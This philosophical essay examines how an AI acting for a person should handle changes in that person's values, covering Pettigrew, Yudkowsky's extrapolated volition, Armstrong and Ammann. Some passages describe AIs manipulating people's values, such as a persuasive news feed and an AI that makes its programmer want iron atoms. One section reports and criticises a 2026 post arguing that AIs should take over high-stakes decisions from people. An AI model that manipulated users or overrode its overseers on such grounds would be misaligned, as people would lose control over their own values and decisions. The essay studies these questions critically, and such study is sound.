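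One way to choose the weights is to count the years the man will hold each view. If he believes for five more years and then spends forty as an unbeliever, his later self gets eight ninths of the weight, and the pledge fails once *p* is above about 0.7. This method is not clearly neutral, because it assumes that every year of a life should count equally in the decision, and someone who thinks his faith is true has no obvious reason to accept that.

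### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew bases the weights on how closely each self is connected to the self now deciding. He takes the idea from Parfit, who had already argued in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that weak psychological connections can make past commitments less binding. Pettigrew considers three kinds of connection: sacrifices that one self made and another benefits from, shared memories and beliefs, and shared values.

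The first of these can give weight even to values that a person has abandoned. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music, giving up time with friends to practise and working hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study particle physics. Her schoolwork has earned her a university place, so she is benefiting from sacrifices that her earlier self made for a different purpose. Pettigrew compares her to a student whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her. The student could reasonably let her grandmother's hopes tip a close decision about going to university, and he thinks it is just as reasonable for Blandine to give some weight to her old ambition.

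One could object that the grandmother died still holding her hopes, whereas Blandine gave hers up. Pettigrew replies that the earlier Blandine never gave anything up either, because that self ceased to exist still holding its values. The reply works only if we already think of Blandine as a series of selves. If she is instead one woman who changed her mind about music, she seems free to release herself from her own ambition.

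Shared memories and beliefs give more weight to the near future than to the distant future. The believer at 23 will remember most of what he knows now, while the radical at 50 will have lost touch with much of her life at 22. The third connection, shared values, gives a later self less weight the more its values differ from present ones. Without this reduction, people would have to work for goals they despise. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli describe a student who cares nothing for money but studies business instead of art because she expects to care about money later. The more weight she gives to that future self, the more alienated she will feel from what she is doing.

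But this connection can undo much of what the weighing was meant to do. In the pledge example, the self who loses his faith shares fewer values with the believer than the self who keeps it, and Pettigrew allows weights to vary with how things turn out. Suppose the later self has three quarters of the weight if he still believes and only half if he does not. The total goes back to 10 − 8p, and the believer should make the pledge however likely he is to lose his faith. The later self who would regret the pledge therefore has less influence over it than the one who still believes. That may be right if the weights are meant to keep a person's choices recognisably his own, but it seems wrong if they are meant to protect people from their younger selves' decisions.

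Strohmaier and Messerli also point out that Pettigrew places few strict requirements on the weights. To narrow them down, he appeals to what is reasonable, which brings moral considerations into a theory of rational choice. This matters more for an AI than for someone making her own decision. The person can settle on weights that feel right to her, but an AI cannot infer them from her behaviour any more than it can infer her values. It can ask her, in which case her present self chooses the weights, or it can supply its own and so take a position on how much her future should count. The weights would also shift as she aged, since each self measures connections from its own position, so an AI that recalculated them every few years might undo its earlier arrangements.

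The AI must also decide which attitudes are values before it weighs them. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who takes pride in facing death without religion, but who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. If Bill's values have changed, the priest should come unless his past selves have enough weight to prevent it. Pettigrew thinks they have not changed, and that terror is interfering with the way Bill's values usually guide his actions. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, who converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, is fatally injured on the way home and asks for a priest. Her request reflects what she now values. On this reading, adjusting the weights would be the wrong remedy for Bill, because his request is a lapse and he has no second set of values to weigh.

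### Comparing one self with another

In the pledge example, 10 for the believer and −6 for the unbeliever are assumed to be on the same scale. The usual way to measure how highly someone values an outcome, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to find out what risks they would take for it. This involves assigning numbers to the person's worst and best outcomes, then looking for the gamble between those two that she considers exactly as good as the outcome in question. The result is a scale for one self at one time. But the two starting numbers are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the method provides no way to align one self's scale with another's.

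The choice of scale can change the answer as much as the choice of weights. If the unbeliever's dislike of the pledge is twice as strong as the AI supposed, the −6 becomes −12. With equal weights, the total is 10 − 11*p*, and the pledge fails once *p* is above 10/11.

One remedy is to give every self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible things that could happen to him. Each new horror becomes the new 0 on his scale and raises the scores of other outcomes, so his lemon ice cream counts for more although he likes it no better. Another remedy is to find things that a person values equally before and after the change. If Aneri joins the police, she may report that she likes chocolate ice cream as much as she did before. But she now values police work more, so a whole life that includes both is worth more to her.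 She can report only that having chocolate instead of vanilla makes the same difference as before. That fixes the size of a unit on the two scales but not where zero lies.

A common unit might be enough in the believer's case if the pledge doesn't affect whether he keeps his faith. If making the payments helps him keep it, the AI also has to know whether life as a whole is worth more to him as an unbeliever than as a believer, because the pledge affects which he becomes.

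Pettigrew's own solution is for people to compare differences in value. Aneri might judge that she values life as a police officer more than she used to, and that the increase is as large as the difference she used to see between that life with chocolate ice cream and the same life with vanilla. Two suitable judgements of this kind fix both the unit and the zero. He thinks it reasonable to expect people to make them, and perhaps it is for someone looking back over a recent change, though Strohmaier and Messerli note that people remember poorly how much they valued things. The believer also needs the comparison before he changes, when he can rely only on his imagination, and L. A. Paul doubts that imagination is enough for the largest changes. An AI could ask people who have already lost their faith, but it would then be comparing strength of feeling between different people, which is the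 harder problem that Pettigrew hoped to avoid.

### One person or a committee

Christine Korsgaard and Marya Schechtman give reasons to reject the idea of a life as a group of selves. In a 1989 reply to Parfit, Korsgaard argued that the need to act unifies a person. Someone with conflicting desires has only one body and must do one thing, so she has to deliberate as a single agent. Most of what she chooses, such as a career or a friendship, takes years to carry out, and in choosing it she already treats the person who will carry it out as herself. Schechtman, in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), argued that people make themselves persons by understanding their lives as unfolding stories, in which each episode gets its meaning from the others. On either account, the believer who wonders what to do about his future doubts is working out how to live one life, so it is a mistake to treat his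 problem as one of dividing votes among the stages of that life.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew says that he should treat himself as a collective of different selves and not as a single unified person. His book allows that a person may be one enduring thing as well as a group, just as the University of Bristol was the same institution in 1925 and 2018 although its members had changed. On this account, the present self is like a chief executive, who makes decisions for the whole corporation for a while and then hands over to a successor. This answers the charge that weighing denies the unity of a person, but not Korsgaard's claim that the unity comes from deliberating as one agent, since a chief executive who adds up the members' preferences is not deliberating in that way. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, Bykvist raised a related doubt in his 2021 review of the book,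 questioning whether this account of persons justifies treating an individual's decision as a problem of social choice.

Hedden's time-slice rationality challenges Pettigrew from the opposite side. *Reasons without Persons* (2015) argues that what a person should rationally think or do at a given time depends only on her state of mind at that time. Her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. On this view, the news that the radical will be a conservative at 50 bears no more directly on what she should do than the news that her aunt is one. She may care about the woman she will become, as she may care about her aunt, but rationality does not require her to give that woman's values any weight. If selves really are as separate as the members of a committee, Pettigrew needs to explain why the present self must consult the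 others. Comparing the present self to a chief executive assumes the duty it is meant to explain, because a real chief executive owes that duty to the company that appointed her.

These objections concern a person deciding about her own life, whereas an AI acts on someone else's behalf. Korsgaard's agent has to identify with her future because she will live it. An AI that manages a person's money from age 20 to 70 will receive instructions from that person at each stage of life, and some of them will conflict. Human trustees face a similar conflict when they manage a fund that must pay one beneficiary an income now and leave capital for another later. They have to be fair to both, but they do not need to think of the two beneficiaries as one person or have a theory of what a person is.

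## The view that the AI should follow idealised values, not forecast ones

On the idealising view, an AI should follow the values a person would reach with more knowledge, argument and self-understanding, even if she never comes to hold them. Pettigrew's committee, by contrast, includes only selves whose values she holds at some point in her life.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduced the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so someone who hands Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in the fuller sense, here box B, his volition. One reason to think Fred wants box B is a forecast that he will open box A, be disappointed and wish he had chosen differently. Another is that he would have asked for box B if he had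 known where the diamond was. Usually both reasons apply, but if Fred drops box A in a river on the way home and never opens it, he will have no regrets even though box B is still the one he wanted.

Yudkowsky had in mind a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity, and "coherent" refers to agreement between different people's volitions. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes three ways to extend a single person's thinking. The AI can imagine the person with more knowledge. A woman who asks for orange juice when the fridge holds only lemonade would probably ask for lemonade if she could see inside. The AI can also imagine the person with more time to consider arguments, as when a man bent on revenge hears at length what feuds do to a society. Or it can imagine the person with more self-knowledge. A campaigner who wants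 to outlaw green shoes may think he is acting out of kindness, and might give up his campaign if he saw how bitter he is towards the people who wear them.

Yudkowsky also included people's wishes about what sort of person to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve is dangerous. An AI that could read Fred's mind would find that his real reason is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concluded that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. In Armstrong's weighted sum, by contrast, a strong enough hatred could outweigh a mild wish to be rid of it.

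### Predicted but not endorsed

Suppose the radical does become a conservative by 50, because she has spent years working two jobs, has stopped reading and watches one partisan television channel every evening. The forecast was accurate, but exhaustion and propaganda gave her no new knowledge or better arguments. On the idealising view, her conservatism should therefore not guide how the inheritance is used, whether she is 22 or 50.

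Now suppose she stays a radical all her life and gives the money to a fund for tenants. Records that no person will ever open show that the fund's projects get tenants evicted, so she will be proud of the gift for the rest of her life. An AI that had read the records should still steer her money elsewhere, because she would have wanted that if she had known about the evictions.

Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation of people's values to leave out influences they would not want included, such as the most appealing trash television. The objections that count are therefore the ones people would make if they knew more and had thought longer, whether or not they ever will. He often wrote as if forecasts were what mattered, as in his promise that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". Taken literally, this would count the screams of people whom propaganda had turned against their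 old ideals.

Arbital argues for acting now on such corrections by imagining that the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence. If they had listed their values, the AI would have promoted glorious death in battle forever. They couldn't have listed better values, because they didn't know them. But they could have noticed that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and told the AI to work out what they would want after much more learning and argument. If they would then reject glorious death, an AI that promoted it until they changed their minds would cause deaths that their own standards, properly applied, condemn. Similarly, someone who expects the evidence to lower her confidence in a belief should already be less confident.

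This goes further than Parfit's point that a person who foresees becoming wiser has already changed her mind. Unlike that person, the Greeks do not know what they will come to think, so they need the AI to work it out for them.

The example is persuasive partly because modern readers already reject glorious death. But modern values are only what history happened to produce, and Yudkowsky accepted that the Greeks might be horrified by parts of our civilisation. The argument is a good reason for the Greeks not to fix their list for ever, but it does not show that their idealised values would look like ours.

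Yudkowsky called the gap between a person and her idealised wishes "distance", and measured it by how hard those wishes would be to explain to her. At a short distance, she would readily agree with the wish. At a medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument, but would then find the wish obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. He thought a friend should act only on short distances, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If the other person, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should not override him. Yudkowsky held genies to a different standard, and saw little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warned him about a fatal wish and then granted it. The difference in standards seems justified only if the genie can predict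 what Fred would think much better than a friend can, so an AI that extrapolates no better than a friend should also act only on short distances.

### "Right" as a fixed question

In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky compared two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, the first computes the sum, while the second computes what it will display, so any number it displays is correct. An AI that aims to give its programmer whatever he wants resembles the second calculator, because it could succeed by making him want iron atoms and then supplying them. Yudkowsky argued that people instead use the word "right" for a fixed question, far too long to write out, about what will keep people from harm, let them have more fun, give them more control over their lives and so on. Changing a person can change her answer to that question but not the correct answer.

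Arbital gives the example of a pill that makes murder seem right. The pill does not make murder right, just as a pill that made someone see seven apples on a table would not change how many were there. On this account, what is right for a person is the result of extrapolating the mind she has at one particular moment. Defenders of present values also start from one moment, but the idealising AI considers how she responds to facts and arguments as well as what she now believes.

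The philosopher Toby Ord tested the theory in the comments with the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky replied that Mary's question already includes her openness to those arguments, so extrapolating it may well lead to everyone's pleasure. He said a drug with the same effect would not count, but admitted that preferring arguments to drugs was itself one of his moral judgements. He also did not think true facts were always safe, since a superintelligence could search through huge numbers of sequences of arguments. He said he would trust some AIs to give him drugs and would not trust others to tell him the truth. Someone must therefore decide which influences are legitimate before Mary's question is fixed, and Mary and her AI might decide differently.

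### The ideal adviser

Philosophers had already worked on similar theories of what is good for a person. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. Peter Railton's 1986 version makes the fully informed person an adviser. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew everything relevant, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. On Railton's theory, a person's good depends on what the adviser would want for him, which may differ from what the adviser would want for himself. A fully informed person would have no use for a library, but he might want his less informed actual self to have one.

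David Sobel argued in 1994 that the adviser's task may be impossible. To compare lives, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside, and knowing some lives this way rules out knowing others. If the believer's adviser fully grasps what it is like to be a well-read sceptic, he can hardly also grasp what it is like to live in a town where nobody has ever questioned the faith. He could try each life in turn and forget it before trying the next, but to compare them he would have to recover all the memories at once. Sobel added that someone with so much experience might see ordinary life as we see life with severe brain damage, and think his ordinary self would be better off dead.

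Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that taking in that much information could change a person so deeply that she need not accept the adviser's authority. David Velleman had raised a different problem for Brandt's theory in 1988. The same fact can be presented in pictures or in different words, and each presentation may affect a person's desires differently. If so, no single presentation is the ideally vivid one. Armstrong's imagined buyer, who values the violin differently once told that it is handmade, is a small example.

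Sobel's objection matters less when the AI is answering a narrow question. To find out whether the radical would still support the tenants' fund if she knew about the evictions, the AI doesn't have to imagine every life she could lead. The objection is much stronger when someone is choosing between whole ways of life, as the believer is. Velleman's objection applies even to the narrow question, because the AI must still decide whether to imagine the radical reading a table of evictions or meeting an evicted family.

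Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls the general position "idealizing subjectivism" and says it has been something like his best guess about ethics. He came to doubt that it could supply an authoritative standard without strong assumptions about where idealisation leads. This is partly because a person needs values to choose between ways of idealising herself, when idealisation was supposed to tell her what to value. He also objects to passively waiting for an ideal self to settle the matter, because he thinks people cannot for ever keep trying to approximate who they would become in ideal conditions, and must actively create themselves.

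### When the order matters

The main difficulty is path dependence, which means that where reflection ends can depend on the route it takes. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* describes a 1950 survey of Americans that shows this on a small scale. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When they asked about the American journalists first, 90% supported them and 73% supported the communist ones. Apparently, people who had just claimed a freedom for their own reporters felt bound to extend it to the other side.

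Longer reflection might remove such differences or make them larger. Yudkowsky conceded in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation* that a person might settle on different values after hearing the arguments in a different order. The AI's method can also change which values result. Armstrong told AXRP that one could extend a person's everyday values to new situations and then fit them to her meta-preferences, or start with the meta-preferences and adjust the everyday values to match. He did not know which would work better.

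Some values have no single natural extension. Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Croatia was then a republic within communist Yugoslavia, so he could support all three causes at once. But the ruling party broke apart in 1990, and Croatia declared independence the following year and was soon at war with the Yugoslav army. If he starts from what he owes Croatia, he may end up fighting for independence. If he starts from Yugoslavia, he may defend the federation, and if he starts from communism, he may decide that both nationalisms distract from workers' interests. He could reach any of these conclusions without getting a fact wrong, and feel that he had finally understood what he always cared about.

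In *Go west, young man!*, Armstrong (2020) argues that most people form strong preferences about the concepts in a mental map, which they draw from the small territory they have explored. He imagines a dying parent who gives a child a map, a compass and the instruction to go west. Neither of them knows that the world is round, and the instruction is clear until the child nears the edge of the map. Learning that the world is round makes the goal less clear. Gaining knowledge, which seems the safest part of idealisation, can therefore remove the assumptions that gave a value its meaning.

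Path dependence does not always lead to trouble. Armstrong told AXRP that the declaration that all men are created equal led fairly directly to votes for women. He considers this a successful extension of a moral value, although it went far beyond what the declaration's writers intended.

### Mahatma Armstrong

A series of changes can also end badly when the person approves of every step. Armstrong describes how this might happen to him in *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death*, whose title uses the initials of coherent extrapolated volition:

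1. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should matter more than animals, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 finds sentience poorly defined and includes all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the boundary of life, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art.
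6. Armstrong 6 sees beauty everywhere and values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong claims only that something like this could happen. He doesn't favour Armstrong 7's values just because they developed from his own, since under torture he could probably be made to accept any values at all. He imagines an objector saying that Armstrong 7 is different, because he is at the end of the path Armstrong himself would choose. Armstrong replies that now he knows where that path leads, he must choose a different one.

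Ord had put the general problem to Yudkowsky in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*. Suppose a person approves of her next set of values, and under those values she would approve of a third set that she now rejects. Ord asked, "Did two good changes make a bad change?" Yudkowsky called this progress, but Armstrong's slide could fit the same description. If each Armstrong accepts any version of himself up to two steps away and rejects any version further off, each accepts the next through all six changes, but Armstrong 1 rejects everyone from Armstrong 4 onwards.

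Some of the reasoning in Armstrong's story is poor. As one commenter noticed, valuing all worthwhile things just means valuing all valuable things, and a cleverer Armstrong 5 ought to have spotted that. The early changes also come from a wish to be better and involve hardly any learning, so the story is strongest as an objection to the part of Yudkowsky's proposal that includes our wishes about who to be. But a critic could use any series of approved steps that ends appallingly, and nobody has shown that more intelligence rules out every such series.

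### Checking against the start

One natural remedy is to let the original person judge the result. A commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed simulating an argument between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7, and accepting the later values only as far as Armstrong 1 became convinced. Another commenter asked whether hypnosis would count as convincing him. The proposal's defender responded by excluding any method that either side would consider manipulative if he had all the facts. But to apply that test, the AI would have to know which facts were morally relevant, and an AI that knew this would have little need to extrapolate anyone's values.

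Another suggestion was to allow only two or three steps at a time and let the resulting person decide whether to raise the limit. This would slow Armstrong's slide but might not stop it, since Armstrong 3 might well choose to continue. Giving the starting person a permanent veto would stop it, but as the same commenter pointed out, a profoundly racist person would then never accept a less racist version of his own values.

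Yudkowsky raised the same problem by asking how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake if it led to that. He thought any good future was guaranteed to contain something that would horrify us, so he hesitated to appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no.

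Horror at the values a person would end up with isn't enough reason to reject them, because interracial marriage once horrified many people, as Armstrong 7's plan does now. A better test is whether the person would accept the new values after hearing the reasons in order, with time to object. This is roughly what Yudkowsky meant by a medium distance. To apply the test, the AI would still have to tell whether the person had been persuaded fairly or manipulated.

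### Acting only where paths agree

Replying to another commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should consider all the orders in which a person might hear the arguments and look for what the results have in common. Earlier, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he wanted the AI to leave options open where it cannot predict the outcome of reflection, and to require less agreement for warnings than for instructions. His example was an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

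However the radical's views develop, she will almost certainly not want to get tenants evicted, so the AI can warn her about the fund. Her possible selves may never agree on whether the state should break up large fortunes, so the AI could suggest that she keep some of the money until she has thought further. This is sensible advice, but while she waits, people who need help now go without it, and she may end up spending the money on a house.

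Someone must also decide which paths to include. A commenter asked Yudkowsky whether hitting a person with an iron rod is an argument. If the AI includes every cause that could change her mind, the paths will lead to very few shared values, but if it includes only the causes its designers consider reasonable, the shared values may reflect the designers' views more than hers.

Armstrong has the opposite worry, that reflection may produce too much agreement. He told the Future of Life Institute that people can easily reach reflective equilibrium, in which their preferences and meta-preferences fit together, by having very simple preferences or almost none. If many different minds end up with similar values, they may have lost most of what they cared about along the way. A commenter on his *Mahatma* essay replied to a similar point that most optimisation processes have many more starting points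 than acceptable end points, which is true but does not address Armstrong's worry. The Yugoslav nationalist could escape his conflict by caring only about his own comfort, and so could everyone else in the country. To tell whether such agreement is an improvement, the AI would have to look at what each person gave up to reach it.

### Giving the reflection to the AI

A more recent proposal is for AIs to make the decisions as well as do the reflecting. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, argues that humanity should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values in response to moral argument. The post draws on *Better Futures*, a 2025 Forethought essay series, for the claim that much of the expected value of the future lies in a narrow range of outcomes close to the best.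 If that is right, locking in today's values could lose almost all of that value.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a correction to people's values can count even if they would never act on it. The post argues that, on many philosophical views, you already have a reason to bring something about if you know that a wiser and more reflective version of you would be motivated to do so. People who learned what ideal reflection recommends would often ignore it, and the post treats this as a reason to let AIs decide. It also offers a compromise in which current human values govern nearby space and the AIs pursue maximal value further away.

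If there are no moral facts for AIs to discover, Bentham's Bulldog wants them to act like a parliament of the moral theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, half the seats might go to the view that only total welfare matters, 30% to views that what matters is how outcomes affect particular people, and 20% to the view that an extra life is good only above some level of welfare. Path dependence makes the seats hard to allocate, because a person might favour total welfare after hearing the arguments in one order and another theory after hearing them in a different order. Any rule for dividing her vote would need a way to decide how much weight each order gets.

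The AIs' values could drift too. Bentham's Bulldog requires them to pass tests before the handover and to remain willing to revise their values afterwards, but only for good reasons. But Armstrong 1 would probably have passed such tests, and every later Armstrong thought his reasons were good.

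## The view that it depends on how the change comes about

An AI that works out what people would think on reflection first has to tell fair persuasion from manipulation. On a fourth view, that distinction alone determines whether a person's later values have authority. They do if a legitimate process produced them, whether or not they match what she wants today or would want under ideal conditions.

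Ammann makes the case with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes through part of a concert, but he suspects his friend hears something in the music that he doesn't, so he spends weeks listening closely until he loves it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz, and the cult uses coercive persuasion and psychoactive drugs to make her love it. Most people think something went wrong in Elsa's case and not in Daniel's, and they can think so without having an opinion about jazz.

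### Why some change is unavoidable

Ammann argues that we cannot avoid the problem by keeping everyone's values as they are, because beings with limited minds cannot live that way. Nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world, so people sometimes meet situations they have never considered and have no attitude towards. To form an attitude, they have to add to their values or alter them. Better contraception, for example, changed people's attitudes to sex, marriage and the role of women, and artificial wombs might change them again in ways nobody can foresee. Anyone who denies that values have to change in this way must suppose that people already have hidden attitudes to everything they will ever encounter, including things they have no concept of.

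Someone who cared only about reducing suffering might need no new values to judge artificial wombs. But most people care about many particular things, such as motherhood and bodily privacy, and these values may not be enough to judge a case that nobody had considered.

If some change is necessary, an AI can harm people by preventing it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on L. A. Paul's work to argue that anchoring people to their current values may keep them from having transformative experiences. Ammann adds the political argument that a society that arbitrarily stopped its members from pursuing new values would deny them the freedom to shape their own lives. An AI should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes nor block legitimate ones, two duties that *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* sets out together.

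### What makes a change legitimate

Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns an institution's procedures. A government that won office fairly can be legitimate even if it chooses bad policies. Ammann judges how a change in values came about because the result is hard to judge impartially. Elsa, for example, now loves jazz, so she naturally thinks that coming to love it was good.

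The two features that matter most in Ammann's account are how far the person directs the process herself and how far she can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up in any week. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology in ways that left her little control.

Finley's case falls between them. Finley had no particular attitude to jazz until a recommender system began showing videos about it, and within weeks was obsessed. Finley had not gone looking for jazz, the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can be addictive. But nobody drugged Finley, and Finley was free to close the app. Ammann thinks the case has some features of both legitimate and illegitimate change, and she allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

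Her account is provisional, and she wants to test it against parenting and education. Those will be hard tests, because parents shape a child's values for years before the child can direct or refuse any of it, yet few people conclude that nobody's values are legitimate.

Requiring that a person be able to turn back also raises a problem. A commenter compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. The commenter thought such a change could be acceptable if the person would approve of it both now and after long reflection, even though they could not halt it. Ammann found this appealing but was wary of relying on what an idealised self would approve, because a person may have several such selves and nobody knows what those selves would say. She accepts that her standard would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

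### Working towards a value

Daniel's weeks of listening are an example of aspiration. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, asked how a person can work towards a value she only partly grasps, and adapted a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from values she already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to and hasn't really changed. If it doesn't, she acquired it by accident or through outside influence, so she did not change herself.

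Callard answers that an aspirant takes her standard from her later self, whereas most theories let the earlier self set it, as when someone decides to be healthier and then tries to live up to the decision. A beginner who is bored by a symphony can believe that she is hearing it badly by the standard of the listener she hopes to become, even though she can't yet say what that listener hears. Her present desires, not her future self, cause the change, but whether they succeed depends on the values she is trying to acquire.

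Callard contrasts this with a newspaper story about an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens and left Wall Street for clown school. He already knew what he wanted and only had to resist other people's expectations. An aspirant is still learning to care about what she pursues, so she needs more help from teachers and friends, though they cannot do the learning for her.

Aspiration does nothing for the believer's predicted atheism, since he is not trying to lose his faith.

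*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants have no real desire for what they pursue, only intellectual respect for it. Many people who come to love music seem to enjoy some of it from the start. That may make aspiration rarer than Callard suggests, but it barely weakens the view that process matters, because someone who enjoys what she is learning can direct her own change as well as someone who only respects it.

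A bigger worry is that Elsa could be an aspirant. She may look up to the cult member she hopes to become, distrust her own boredom and depend on mentors to tell her what she is missing. All of this is true of Daniel too but, unlike Elsa, he can stop. Aspiration therefore makes a change legitimate only if the person can still abandon it.

### Converting and drifting

Many changes are not projects. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit first describes people who knowingly make an irrevocable choice that will transform their beliefs and desires. She calls this opting, and her examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved. A convert also knows her life is about to change, but she feels she has no choice, and she comes to see her old life as wrong or even wicked. Someone who drifts makes a series of small decisions and sees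 only in retrospect that they determined the course of her life. Ullmann-Margalit gives drug addiction as an example of drifting.

The same outward act can result from different kinds of choice. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, which she regards as closer to an ordinary decision than to a conversion. An AI that observed only a baptism could not tell whether it reflected a decision of this kind or a conversion.

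Ullmann-Margalit was exploring the limits of decision theory and did not rank these changes by legitimacy, but Ammann's features suggest a ranking. A drifter directs each step but never the change as a whole, and she may be unable to turn back by the time she notices it. Yet Ullmann-Margalit also suggests taking small steps when a decision is too big to make rationally. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent chair. These people know what they are testing and can still turn back. An AI could make drifting more like this by pointing out where a series of small decisions is heading while the person can still reverse them.

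Callard's aspirants also take small steps, so there may be no single moment at which they agree to be changed. According to a review of *Aspiration* in The Philosophers' Magazine, she rejects the assumption that a person first decides to be transformed and the transformation then happens by itself. If she is right, an AI cannot establish legitimacy by recording consent at the start, and would have to keep checking as the change proceeds.

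### Wants that shrink to fit

Some predictable changes happen without anyone persuading the person. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants adjust to what they can get. If only satisfying wants matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. Elster thought that satisfying wants could not by itself be a sound basis for justice, since the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he could not get them.

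The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and oppression. Sen cited a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. They then began to demand water and electricity.

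Suppose an AI predicts that a woman will soon marry a man who will control her money and friendships, and that within ten years she will say she wants nothing more. On the process view, even a very reliable prediction gives the AI no reason to plan around her later contentment, because her husband's control will have produced it.

Not all adaptation is suspect. A climber who loses the use of her legs may come to care less about mountains and more about painting, and nobody should try to restore her old desire. Elster contrasted the fox, whose desires change without his knowledge, with people who deliberately train their desires to fit what is possible, as Stoics and Buddhists do. He called this character planning. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argued instead that the difference lies in the result, because character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences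 and sour grapes does not. For instance, the fox might no longer want the grapes even though he still prefers sweet fruit to sour and has no grounds for thinking that these grapes are sour.

Checking for coherence would help an AI detect a case like the fox's but might miss one like the wife's, since after enough years of confinement her wants may be perfectly consistent. Nussbaum avoided this problem by listing things, such as health and bodily safety, that every person should be able to have whatever she has come to want. The list is a standard for outcomes, so anyone who adopts it no longer judges by process alone. A defender of the process view could instead check whether the person had real alternatives and knew about them. The villagers began to want more when they learned that more was possible, which suggests that their earlier contentment depended on not knowing. An AI could tell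 the wife about her alternatives, and help her reach them, without first declaring her wants mistaken.

### Two conservatives with the same opinions

Suppose the radical has become a conservative by 50 and wants to keep her inheritance for her family. In one version of her life, she works in local government, where she sees two housing schemes fail and one succeed. She argues for years with a colleague, reads books from both sides and changes her mind one issue at a time, twice changing it back.

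In the other version, she reads the news on an app whose owner works for a political campaign. The app tries out stories on her, keeps the ones that shift her views, and shows them to her when she is tired. She thinks she is just keeping up with events. At 50, she holds the same opinions in both versions and defends them in the same words.

| Test | Argument and experience | Persuasive feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
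| Did she direct the change? | Yes, with help from others | Hardly at all |
| Could she have turned back? | Yes, and she did so twice | She could have closed the app, but saw no reason to |
| Did she know it was happening? | Yes, issue by issue | No, she drifted |
| Did she know the alternatives? | Yes, from both sides | Less and less, as the feed left them out |

In real life, the first woman might owe some of her conservatism to her colleague's charm, and the second might have read some good arguments. The system chose those arguments because they persuaded her, but they could still be sound. She can check a claim about housing against the evidence wherever she heard it, but she has no similar way to check whether order matters more than equality. The origin of a change therefore matters most when the change is a replacement rather than a discovery.

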